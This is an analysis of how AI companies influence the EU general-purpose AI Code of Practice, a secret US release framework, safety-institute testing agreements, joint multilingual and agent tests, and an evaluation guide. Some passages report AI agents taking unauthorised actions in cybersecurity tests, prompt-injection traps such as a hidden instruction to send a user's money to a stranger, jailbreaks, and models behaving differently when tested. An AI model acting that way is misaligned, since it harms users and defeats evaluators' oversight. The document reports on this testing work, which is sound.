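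Anyone can follow the changes through the published drafts. The third draft contained two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs had left out key performance indicators, sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and added a form on which companies could document a model in one place. The final safety and security chapter has ten commitments. Having fewer commitments doesn't necessarily make the code weaker, since drafters can merge them, but companies have more freedom when they report in their own words than when they have to meet a fixed indicator.

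Fundamental rights caused a sharper dispute. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the drafters left risks to these rights off the list that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The drafters reasoned that these developers cannot foresee every later use of their models, so the companies that build applications should be responsible. Human rights groups called this a downgrading. The final Code keeps the shorter list but also requires developers to look for other systemic risks their model could cause, considering a broad set of factors. The firm describes this as an attempt to "split the difference".

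Model providers took part in the plenary sessions and also attended workshops with the chairs that were not open to other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German organisation LobbyControl in April 2025, argues that this access helped large technology companies weaken the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups drew on interviews and lobby papers, and that they saw "structural advantages" for the companies. One of the papers came from Meta, which had confidentially called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

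The criticism continued as the text neared completion. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (June 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access at the last stage.

In its 2024 call for participants, the Commission had described model providers as the main addressees of the Code and promised to draw up minutes of the workshops for everyone in the plenary. In June 2025 the two campaign groups filed a separate complaint with the European Ombudsman. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that it concerned alleged conflicts of interest among consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The groups said at the time that the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

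The Commission's reason for the workshops is sound when companies are providing evidence. Only a model provider knows whether a proposed test would take a day or three months, and it may not want to explain why in front of its competitors. The reason is much weaker when companies complain about overreach, because that is a preference that the other 1,000 participants should have been able to hear and answer. Minutes help only if they record which company asked for what. Corporate Europe Observatory shows that companies had better access and wanted a weaker text, but it doesn't show that they caused the chairs to drop an indicator, which the chairs may have done for their own reasons.

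Some of those involved openly acknowledged the companies' influence. When the Commission published the Code, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, told the privacy association IAPP that "model providers obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code. He also said members of Parliament had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

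By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta took part in the consultation but refused to sign.

The argument has since moved to whether the Code matches the AI Act. Because both texts are public, a member of the European Parliament was able to compare them and complain of possible discrepancies. The Ombudswoman then asked the Commission for more clarity, as described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

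### The American talks on release standards

In 2026 the US government involved far fewer participants in working out its framework for testing new models, and it published no draft. In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier plan would have made a 90-day review compulsory, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). The government had until 1 August to produce a voluntary framework. In early July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the government's talks with companies covered benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models at home and abroad.

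The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies submitted their edits in late July, and did so jointly, according to the law blog Data Privacy + Security Insider. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, adds that a White House official mentioned contacts with "many more" companies. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met officials to go through the finished framework. Gao reports that the officials told them the government would not ask for voluntary tests of downloadable models for now.

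The companies negotiated under some government pressure. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI had limited the release of another model at the government's request. Gao quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system" because a company can hardly refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. If officials later present the framework abroad as something industry agreed to, their account will be incomplete unless it mentions this pressure.

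Outsiders have learned little about the text of the White House AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. In September, more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked officials a month later about industry's influence on it.

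The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Its index gives the framework's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date, 31 July 2026, and its length, seven pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld the text under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, which protect classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. It did not invoke Exemption 4, which protects companies' trade secrets, for the framework. The Exemption 5 claim may be hard to sustain for anything that companies with their own interests have read and edited, but a valid claim of classification would be enough by itself to withhold the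 text.

| What an outsider can learn | US public request for comment | EU Code of Practice | US release framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | The questions or the draft, and usually the final version | Three drafts and the final version | Title, date and length, plus a few provisions that reporters heard about |
| Who took part | Nearly everyone who replied, by name | The chairs by name, and the approximate number of participants | Some of the companies, from press reports |
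| Who asked for what | Most of it, from the posted replies | Only part, from published positions and lobby papers | Only that three companies sent edits |
| What changed | A comparison of draft and final text, sometimes with reasons | A comparison of four texts, with some explanations from the chairs | Nothing about the wording |
| Who accepted the result | Often unknown, because guidance needs no signature | The signatories by name | No official list |

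The government could publish who reviews a model and how long the review takes without publishing the tests. The Next Web convincingly offers this as an answer to the one serious argument for secrecy, that a published framework could show attackers what the government checks and what it does not. The government could also name the companies that commented on the draft without helping attackers. The closed process took two months from the order to the finished text, while the EU needed more than nine for its Code. But the Code is many times longer than the seven-page American framework, and publishing that framework in August would not have delayed anything.

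The White House was more open about a second agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which it presented on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points on internal controls and independent audits, with no means of enforcement. The public does not know how the companies and the White House arrived at the wording.

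For other governments, the unpublished framework is the more important of the two. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access to American models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute needs early access to test unreleased American models, so a framework it may never have seen could determine what evidence it can bring to the Network.

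## Obtaining technical evidence through testing agreements and joint tests

In a consultation, companies tell an institute about their models, but staff have to test the models themselves to check what they are told. To test an unreleased model, they normally need an agreement with the developer. These agreements give institutes access to the newest systems, but outsiders see little of the work. Institutes also run joint tests with one another, mostly on models that anyone can download. This work is much more open, but it has covered only a few models and has focused on testing methods.

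### How a testing agreement works

The British agreements are statements of intent and are not legally binding. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the science ministry, signing for the government, and OpenAI agreed on testing only that they "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with the British institute and develop a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind offered more in December of the same year. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months, gives the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models.

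The Google DeepMind memorandum also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to ministries and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The institute's parent ministry is therefore discussing products with a company whose models the institute tests. The two sides agreed that the memorandum would neither help nor harm Google in future tenders. That clause addresses procurement law, but the ministry still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

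According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to align with the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces the May 2026 agreements and explains how the testing works, but does not give the agreements' text or legal form.

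The developer first gives the institute access to the model, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn that the refusal works, but not what the model could do if someone got around it. According to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, so its staff could look for weak points without guessing how the defences worked.

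By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, and its agreements also allow tests after release. Under some agreements, companies also help develop the evaluation methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company developing datasets and workflows for evaluations with its government partners. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* sets out the British side of that work, which includes methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. A company with this kind of agreement can influence the results through the methods it helps develop as well as the model it supplies.

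Research agreements go further than testing agreements. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces shared access to data and ideas, and joint publications. One topic is how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which Google DeepMind (2025) presents as a continuation of its own earlier research. The company probably knows more about the subject than any government does, but a foreign official should not treat a joint paper as an independent check on the company's approach.

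The results of American tests can reach agencies well beyond CAISI. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST's 2024 fact sheet on the launch of the Network, the taskforce started with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. A developer that signs with a standards agency may therefore also be showing its model to the military and the intelligence services. NIST adds that the agreements support testing in classified environments. The developer learns enough to improve its product, but any improvements are voluntary.

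How much the public learns varies. NIST's announcement gives little more than the number of American evaluations, about 40. The British institute sometimes publishes results with the companies' names. In July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges and found 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. None of the actions caused real-world harm. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

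As a final step, institute staff turn findings about one company's model into general advice. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI's contributions to the Network's San Diego meeting drew on work "in close concert with industry and the scientific community". Staff can leave out the company's name, which protects trade secrets but also hides where a lesson came from. If only three or four developers give an institute deep access, its general advice may suit their models best, and outsiders will have trouble noticing.

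Methods also spread through software. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing tool, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). If British engineers change Inspect after a private test, the change can reach foreign testers long before any government negotiates a text about it.

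### The Network's joint tests

The Network ran its pilot in October and November 2024. Staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages. They knew the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy for the model, but they mainly wanted to find out whether the three institutes could get the same results.

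American, British and Singaporean teams initially got different results when they tested the same model in mathematics. The Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way the software extracted the final result from the text. After correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

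On the reading test, the Americans measured a score of 82.7, the Singaporeans 77.5 and the British 73.3, and this time the difference was not caused by a bug. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions. Testers' effort alone can therefore change a score by more than nine points, which gives companies an interest in how hard testers try. A developer may want a thorough effort when the test measures a selling point and a less thorough one when it measures skill at cyberattacks, and it can defend either as sound method.

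The pilot also showed that the model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The Network made language the subject of its next exercise, whose main report first came out in June 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States is not on the list. The institutes tested two models that are free to download, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google, in ten languages including Cantonese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

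People who knew each language judged the answers and, on average, found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report withholds which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English and weakest against jailbreaking, although on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages. A third AI model also judged the answers, and its judgments differed from the humans' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often rated answers as acceptable when they opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

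Translation caused problems that a single institute might have missed. The Canadian team found that one prompt, meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, could not test for infringement under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, trying several AI judges and running every test more than once.

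The developers had no visible part in the multilingual test, but industry strongly influenced its content. Of the 699 English prompts, 400 came from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium of companies and universities, 251 from a Meta project, and 48 from a Japanese research institute. About 93% of the prompts therefore came from industry or from a body in which it takes part, and Meta's prompts helped define what counts as a jailbreak. The institutes chose these collections because they were reputable and well documented, and few public alternatives exist.

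The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which used only Mistral Large. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports more than 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks.

The exercise that the Network presented in Vancouver in July 2025 tested only AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest the members had run. The same nine members took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

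To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent running on a large model that is not available for download passed about 46% of the tasks on average, while the agent running on a smaller, downloadable model passed about 23%.

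These pass rates can be misleading because they do not measure safety alone. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not get a tool to work. In the Canadian institute's tests, for example, the smaller model did 8 percentage points better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A company that quoted only the score would leave out this explanation and make the model look safer in Farsi.

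AI judges did worse with agents than with conversations. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The institutes concluded that testers should settle such cases before the test starts.

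In the cybersecurity part of the third joint testing exercise, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two downloadable models on two sets of hacking puzzles. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the Office contributed technical expertise, so a regulator that can fine developers was helping to work out how to test their products. The teams varied one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on the text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), brought almost no extra successes. Faulty test environments mattered more, and a keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave a file the wrong name, which made four of ten attempts fail.

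The report's closing advice mistakenly swaps the results for two models. In the analysis, Model E got worse when testers raised the "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are, while Model F hardly changed. An official who takes only the summary into a meeting would therefore pass on the opposite of what the institutes measured.

Seah and colleagues identify all six models only by letters. Four were downloadable and two, an agent and a judge, were closed. The report lists no developer as a participant and does not state whether the makers of the closed models knew about the exercise. The United States did not participate, but the institutes used a version of one puzzle set that CAISI had built. The Australian Government reports that Australia brought in outside organisations, including Mileva Security Labs.

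South Korea and Singapore later continued this work with a joint test of AI agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the test's 12 everyday office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and the five kinds of data leak it covered. After the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, UK AISI wrote that further work on best practice by the Network's members would give agents particular attention.

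The institutes can test downloadable models without anyone's permission and publish the details. However, companies reserve some of their most capable models for paying customers or selected partners, and advice from the joint tests may not apply to those models. Seah and colleagues themselves warn that more capable models might well use the larger token limit.

### Singapore's projects with companies

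Singapore has also tested models with their developers. *Safer together*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the regulator IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation worked with Anthropic on red-teaming across languages and cultural contexts. Red-teaming means trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. A developer in San Francisco may not recognise an insult in Malay or a religious slur that only Singaporeans would understand, so it has good reason to want this help. Singapore gains experience with a leading model, which its institute can use when it leads international tests. The drawback is that the developer learns about the test before its design is final. In the multilingual exercise, by contrast, the institutes needed only the published models from Mistral and Google.

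In Singapore's 2025 pilot, specialist testers assessed finished AI applications with the organisations that use them. A hospital, for example, might use a language model to summarise patient records. It cannot tell from a good score for the model whether the summaries leave out allergies. To find out, a tester has to examine the hospital's own system, including the records it draws on and the staff who check the output.

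Singapore's institute now promotes this approach internationally. For the July 2026 meeting, it wrote a paper on testing whole AI systems rather than just models. According to UK AISI, the paper covers realistic test environments and ways to measure how a system reached its result. The pilot may well have informed the paper. However, the selection of cases is a weakness, because organisations that volunteer an application for testing are unlikely to start with their worst one.

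### When companies or governments hold back evidence

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute would need new legislation to make a company share a model. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute its new model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

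The company was acting partly at the US government's request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies". About two weeks later the administration withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without assured access and conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted.

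The usual answer, a legal duty to cooperate like the one the EU AI Office enforces, normally applies to companies that offer a model in the country concerned. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, so a British law tied to sales in Britain might not have covered it. A wider law would have left the company with a legal order from London and a contrary request from Washington, and might also have made its engineers less willing to volunteer information.

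The United States has taken a small step towards imposing its own duties on AI developers. On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Foreign institutes will benefit only if the American government shares the reports with them.

Even a cooperative company chooses much of what an institute sees, including which model and version to submit and how long before release. In July 2026, for example, the British institute tested Mythos 5, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic announced it, so for a time its published evidence concerned the older model. The OpenAI model in the same tests ran without its filters against cyber misuse. This was useful for measuring what the model can do, but the result is weak evidence about the product that customers use. Such evidence can mislead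 an official who doesn't know which version the institute tested, even if everyone acted in good faith.

Deeper access helps, because a tester who can see how a safeguard works is harder to impress with a well-chosen demonstration. Common rules on disclosure also help. After the pilot, the institutes discussed registering a test's design in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would make it harder to drop an unwelcome finding. In a paper summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian institute argues for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state a test's purpose and method openly and withhold only sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or working jailbreaks. This rule covers what testers publish but not what companies show them. A simple addition would be for every report to list what the institute asked for and did not get.

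Governments hold back evidence as well. If CAISI tests a model in a classified environment, it may be unable to tell a Kenyan or even a British colleague what it found. The models themselves have also become sensitive. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg, as cited by Stan, reported that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An American official would have to be careful about describing such a model's weaknesses at an international meeting.

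This may be one reason the Network produces so much advice on method. Advice to check whether the agent could open the file is safe to share with anyone, unlike a finding that a particular model can break into a particular system.

Institutes can obtain more evidence by working in pairs, because two close allies can agree on secrecy rules more easily than ten members can. In May 2026, for example, Australia and the UK agreed to share information on new AI capabilities and risks, as set out in the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). However, a country without such partners depends on what the others publish, and it may be asked to approve a common text without having seen the evidence behind it.

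### Reading a joint test for industry influence

Readers can ask six questions to look for industry influence in a published joint test. The answers below are for the 2025 test of agents.

| Question | Why it matters | The 2025 test of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the institutes need a company's permission? | A company that can refuse can also set conditions | Not for the four downloadable models; unclear for the two closed ones |
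| Who wrote the tasks? | The author decides what counts as a failure | Mostly public benchmarks, including one published by Scale AI; Kenya wrote ten tasks |
| Did a developer help with the set-up or comment on the results? | Comments can correct errors or soften findings | The report mentions no such step |
| Can readers match each score to a model and version? | Without names, nobody can check the result against a company's own statements | No, the models appear only as letters |
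| Who provided money or staff? | Helpers can influence the choice of topics | The institutes, with outside organisations helping Australia |
| Whom does the advice on method favour? | Technical advice can make one company's product look better | No obvious favourite; the main advice applies to any model |

Money is the hardest to trace, because it may reach an institute through a different project. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to one of the British institute's research programmes, and that Microsoft also contributed. In 2024, according to NIST, a fund backed by leading developers and philanthropists put $1 million towards the Network's research agenda on AI-generated content. Neither payment was for a joint test, so a reader who checks only the test report would not find either.

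Industry involvement in the 2025 test is clearest in the borrowed benchmarks. The Singapore and UK institutes led the work and are the ones to ask about questions the report leaves open.

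## Agreeing on a common text in the international network of institutes

The Network's members learned from joint tests how easily two teams can get different scores from the same model. To turn such lessons into advice for others, all ten members had to agree on the same text. Their first best practice guide, a 20-page document from July 2026, covers automated evaluation of language models, in which software or a second AI model grades the answers.

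Companies had several chances to influence the guide. They worked with CAISI on the tests behind an American draft, could comment on that draft, and attended the Network's meetings in San Diego and Seoul. But their influence is hard to trace because the guide has no acknowledgements and names no AI company.

### What the guide recommends, and for whom

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, the outside testers businesses and governments will need when choosing AI systems. The network expects many of these evaluators to be new to the work and short of money, and assumes they will use existing tests, mostly public benchmarks.

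An evaluator should first write down why it is testing and what it wants to measure. If a bank wants a model to answer questions about mortgages, a high score in school mathematics is weak evidence that the model will do this well. The evaluator should then read some of the benchmark's questions, check that they are hard enough to distinguish between good models, and consider whether the model could have seen the answers in training.

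An evaluator comparing models should grade them all in the same way. It may give them different instructions if it wants to know the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. It should work out these instructions on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Otherwise the score would partly measure how well the evaluator had fitted its instructions to the questions. With a benchmark of 200 questions, it might use 4 for first experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score.

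Much of the remaining advice covers keeping records and finding mistakes. Evaluators should note the model's version, its settings, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards were on. They should start with small runs, keep complete logs, read the transcripts, and compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a sample. They should also report when a model's output mentions that it is being tested, since the model may behave differently in real use. The Network concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output does not mention it.

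The guide does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving a user. It also excludes assessments that need specialist knowledge, studies of how much a model helps people compared with an internet search, and the building of new tests.

These gaps suit developers in one respect, because a failed safeguard test is more embarrassing than a mediocre score in mathematics. However, a simpler explanation than industry influence is that the Network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, and has left the other kinds for possible later guides.

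The choice of intended readers probably matters more to companies. NIST wrote its draft for both developers and outside testers, but the Network wrote its guide only for outside testers. The guide therefore gives developers no advice on testing their own models, and most published scores come from those tests.

### The American draft and the comments on it

The Network's guide refers to NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on benchmark evaluations, ten times, usually to point readers to more detail. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects CAISI's experience of "partnering with leading U.S. AI organizations" to evaluate frontier models, along with research at NIST and elsewhere. Industry input therefore very likely entered the draft before anyone commented on it. NIST does not name the organisations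 or say which practices they influenced.

Anyone could email comments until 31 March. American agencies normally post such comments, but NIST said it did not plan to, though the emails might still be subject to public disclosure. A journalist or researcher could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

NIST has been more open with similar texts. Its *Guidelines* (2024) offered a public docket as well as an email address for comments on AI 800-1, NIST's draft on the misuse of powerful models. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* (2025) told contributors that their submissions would become part of the public record. The agency wrote that it may release comments on AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026.

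A request for information on the security of AI agents, which ran at about the same time, shows the difference. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies and names the senders. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the government's existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that has permission to act and then causes harm. Officials who hear that argument at an international meeting can look up who made it.

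Companies can also publish their comments themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, published comments on AI 800-1 in *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) and on the testing outline in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). The second drew on a consensus among the Forum's member firms, so readers can't tell which member asked for what. Neither the Forum nor any AI company seems to have published a comment on AI 800-2.

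The comments that did become public came from elsewhere. The Box Commons, a small group, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to treat behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation, and pointed out that insurers and certifiers increasingly rely on test results. The largest known comment came from civil society. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined 17 other organisations in signing the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which asks NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. The letter also praises NIST's work on making evaluations more valid and reproducible.

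Neither of the coalition's requests appears in the Network's guide. Its hiring example explains that an employer may want software that misses few strong candidates or software that lets few weak ones through, depending on its business aims. It does not suggest checking whether the software rejects qualified women or disabled applicants more often than other qualified applicants.

This does not prove that anyone ignored the letter. The coalition sent it to NIST, not to the Network, and the Network refers readers to a Singaporean testing kit for the hiring example. A final version of AI 800-2 could show what NIST did with the request, but NIST does not seem to have published one.

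### From San Diego to Seoul

CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in early December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology described it as an opportunity for exchanges between government, academia and industry. NIST mentions guests from industry and "other technical organizations", but neither body names a company.

On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions. UK AISI reports that members agreed an evaluation needs a clear objective, a transparent and repeatable method, settings that suit its purpose, quality checks, and results that hold up outside the test. They also wanted evaluators to report each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

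The timing weakened the American consultation. The Network announced its consensus two weeks after CAISI released its draft of AI 800-2 and more than six weeks before the comment period ended. NIST wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. A company or civil rights group that commented in March was therefore responding to ideas that ten members had already accepted in outline. A government that wants comments to influence an international agreement should collect them before it meets its partners, or at least tell them that its position may change.

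The UK, as coordinator, had said it would lead in turning this consensus into more detailed advice. Each page of the guide is headed "OFFICIAL", the British government's marking for routine documents, which also suggests that British staff managed the text.

The guide's bibliography lists twelve web sources as accessed on 27 March, four days before NIST's deadline. But one of them is a Singaporean document dated 20 May, so someone must have updated the list later. CAISI staff therefore had time to bring points from the comments into the guide, though there is no public evidence that they did.

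Three of the eight areas of consensus did not become recommendations in the guide. Two of them, separate reports and readable findings, concern how evaluators present results. The guide broadly follows the first two parts of AI 800-2 but not the third, which covers analysing and reporting results. It also has no template for test reports, although the Network had called templates an effective method in February.

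It is harder to explain why the text leaves out languages and cultures, because the Network's joint test had found safeguards slightly weaker outside English. A developer whose model does badly in Swahili benefits if evaluators test only in English. There is no evidence that a developer asked for the omission, and the Network gives no reason for it.

In July 2026, the members met in Seoul alongside ICML, another machine-learning conference. UK AISI reports that industry leaders and civil society organisations attended, and that the meeting coincided with the guide's completion. The published accounts of the San Diego meeting do not mention civil society. Industry had taken part in the discussions that produced the open questions, but civil society representatives joined when there was little left to change, unless they had seen an earlier draft.

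The Network has not published a guest list for Seoul either. ETRI and the AI Safety Institute's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)* (2026), held on 7 and 8 July, was the Korean institute's own conference and had Microsoft and Google among its partners. Nothing connects it to the Network's meeting, so it is not evidence that either company attended that meeting.

The five open questions fared differently.

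| Question from February | In the July guide | Separate paper by a member |
|---|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how harm could happen? | Mentions threat models as one possible source of evidence | None announced |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are limited? | Still open | France: ask which decision the result will inform, then start with light tests |
| How much should evaluators share? | Keep full logs and settings; no general rule on what to publish | Canada: be open about purpose and method, withhold sensitive details |
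| How flexible should report templates be? | No template | None announced |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems? | Covers models only | Singapore: build realistic tests around the whole system |

### Following recommendations back to their sources

The advice to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for final testing has the clearest history. Machine-learning researchers were doing this long before the institutes existed. The British institute's protocol sets out the rule, and both institutes had followed it when testing OpenAI's o1. They did not need a company to suggest the rule, though o1 gave them a case to practise on.

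The guide's advice on defining what a test measures probably comes from academic research. The guide usually calls the thing an evaluator wants to measure a "construct", but one list calls it a "phenomenon", and a sudden change of vocabulary is often a sign of borrowed text. The most likely source is *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which is the first entry in the bibliography and has a checklist in very similar words. Most of its authors are academics, and some work at the British institute.

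The bibliography also includes company research. Its 27 entries give no affiliations, but some authors are well known. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote four entries, three with her Microsoft colleagues Alexandra Chouldechova and Solon Barocas. The fourth, on building a science of evaluation, also has authors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A fifth entry comes from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, a company that tests models for developers.

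At least five of the 27 works therefore have authors from companies. In one, Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluating AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face, and the guide's language of constructs and validity fits that view well. But the Network does not cite any of the five beside a particular recommendation, so readers cannot tell which sentences they influenced.

The institutes had more influence on the list than any company. Cozmin Ududec of the British institute is an author of seven entries. The government publications come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the EU, and none come from the other six members. The two software tools that the guide repeatedly cites as examples are British and Singaporean. A Korean company that had worked closely with its own institute would find little sign of that work in the guide.

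Another recommendation comes from the United States. The Network gives evaluators three principles for designing a test procedure, which it credits to AI 800-2: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The principles can't be traced beyond the unnamed organisations that had worked with CAISI. A developer that found tests too expensive might have asked for cost control, but so might government testers who were short of computing power.

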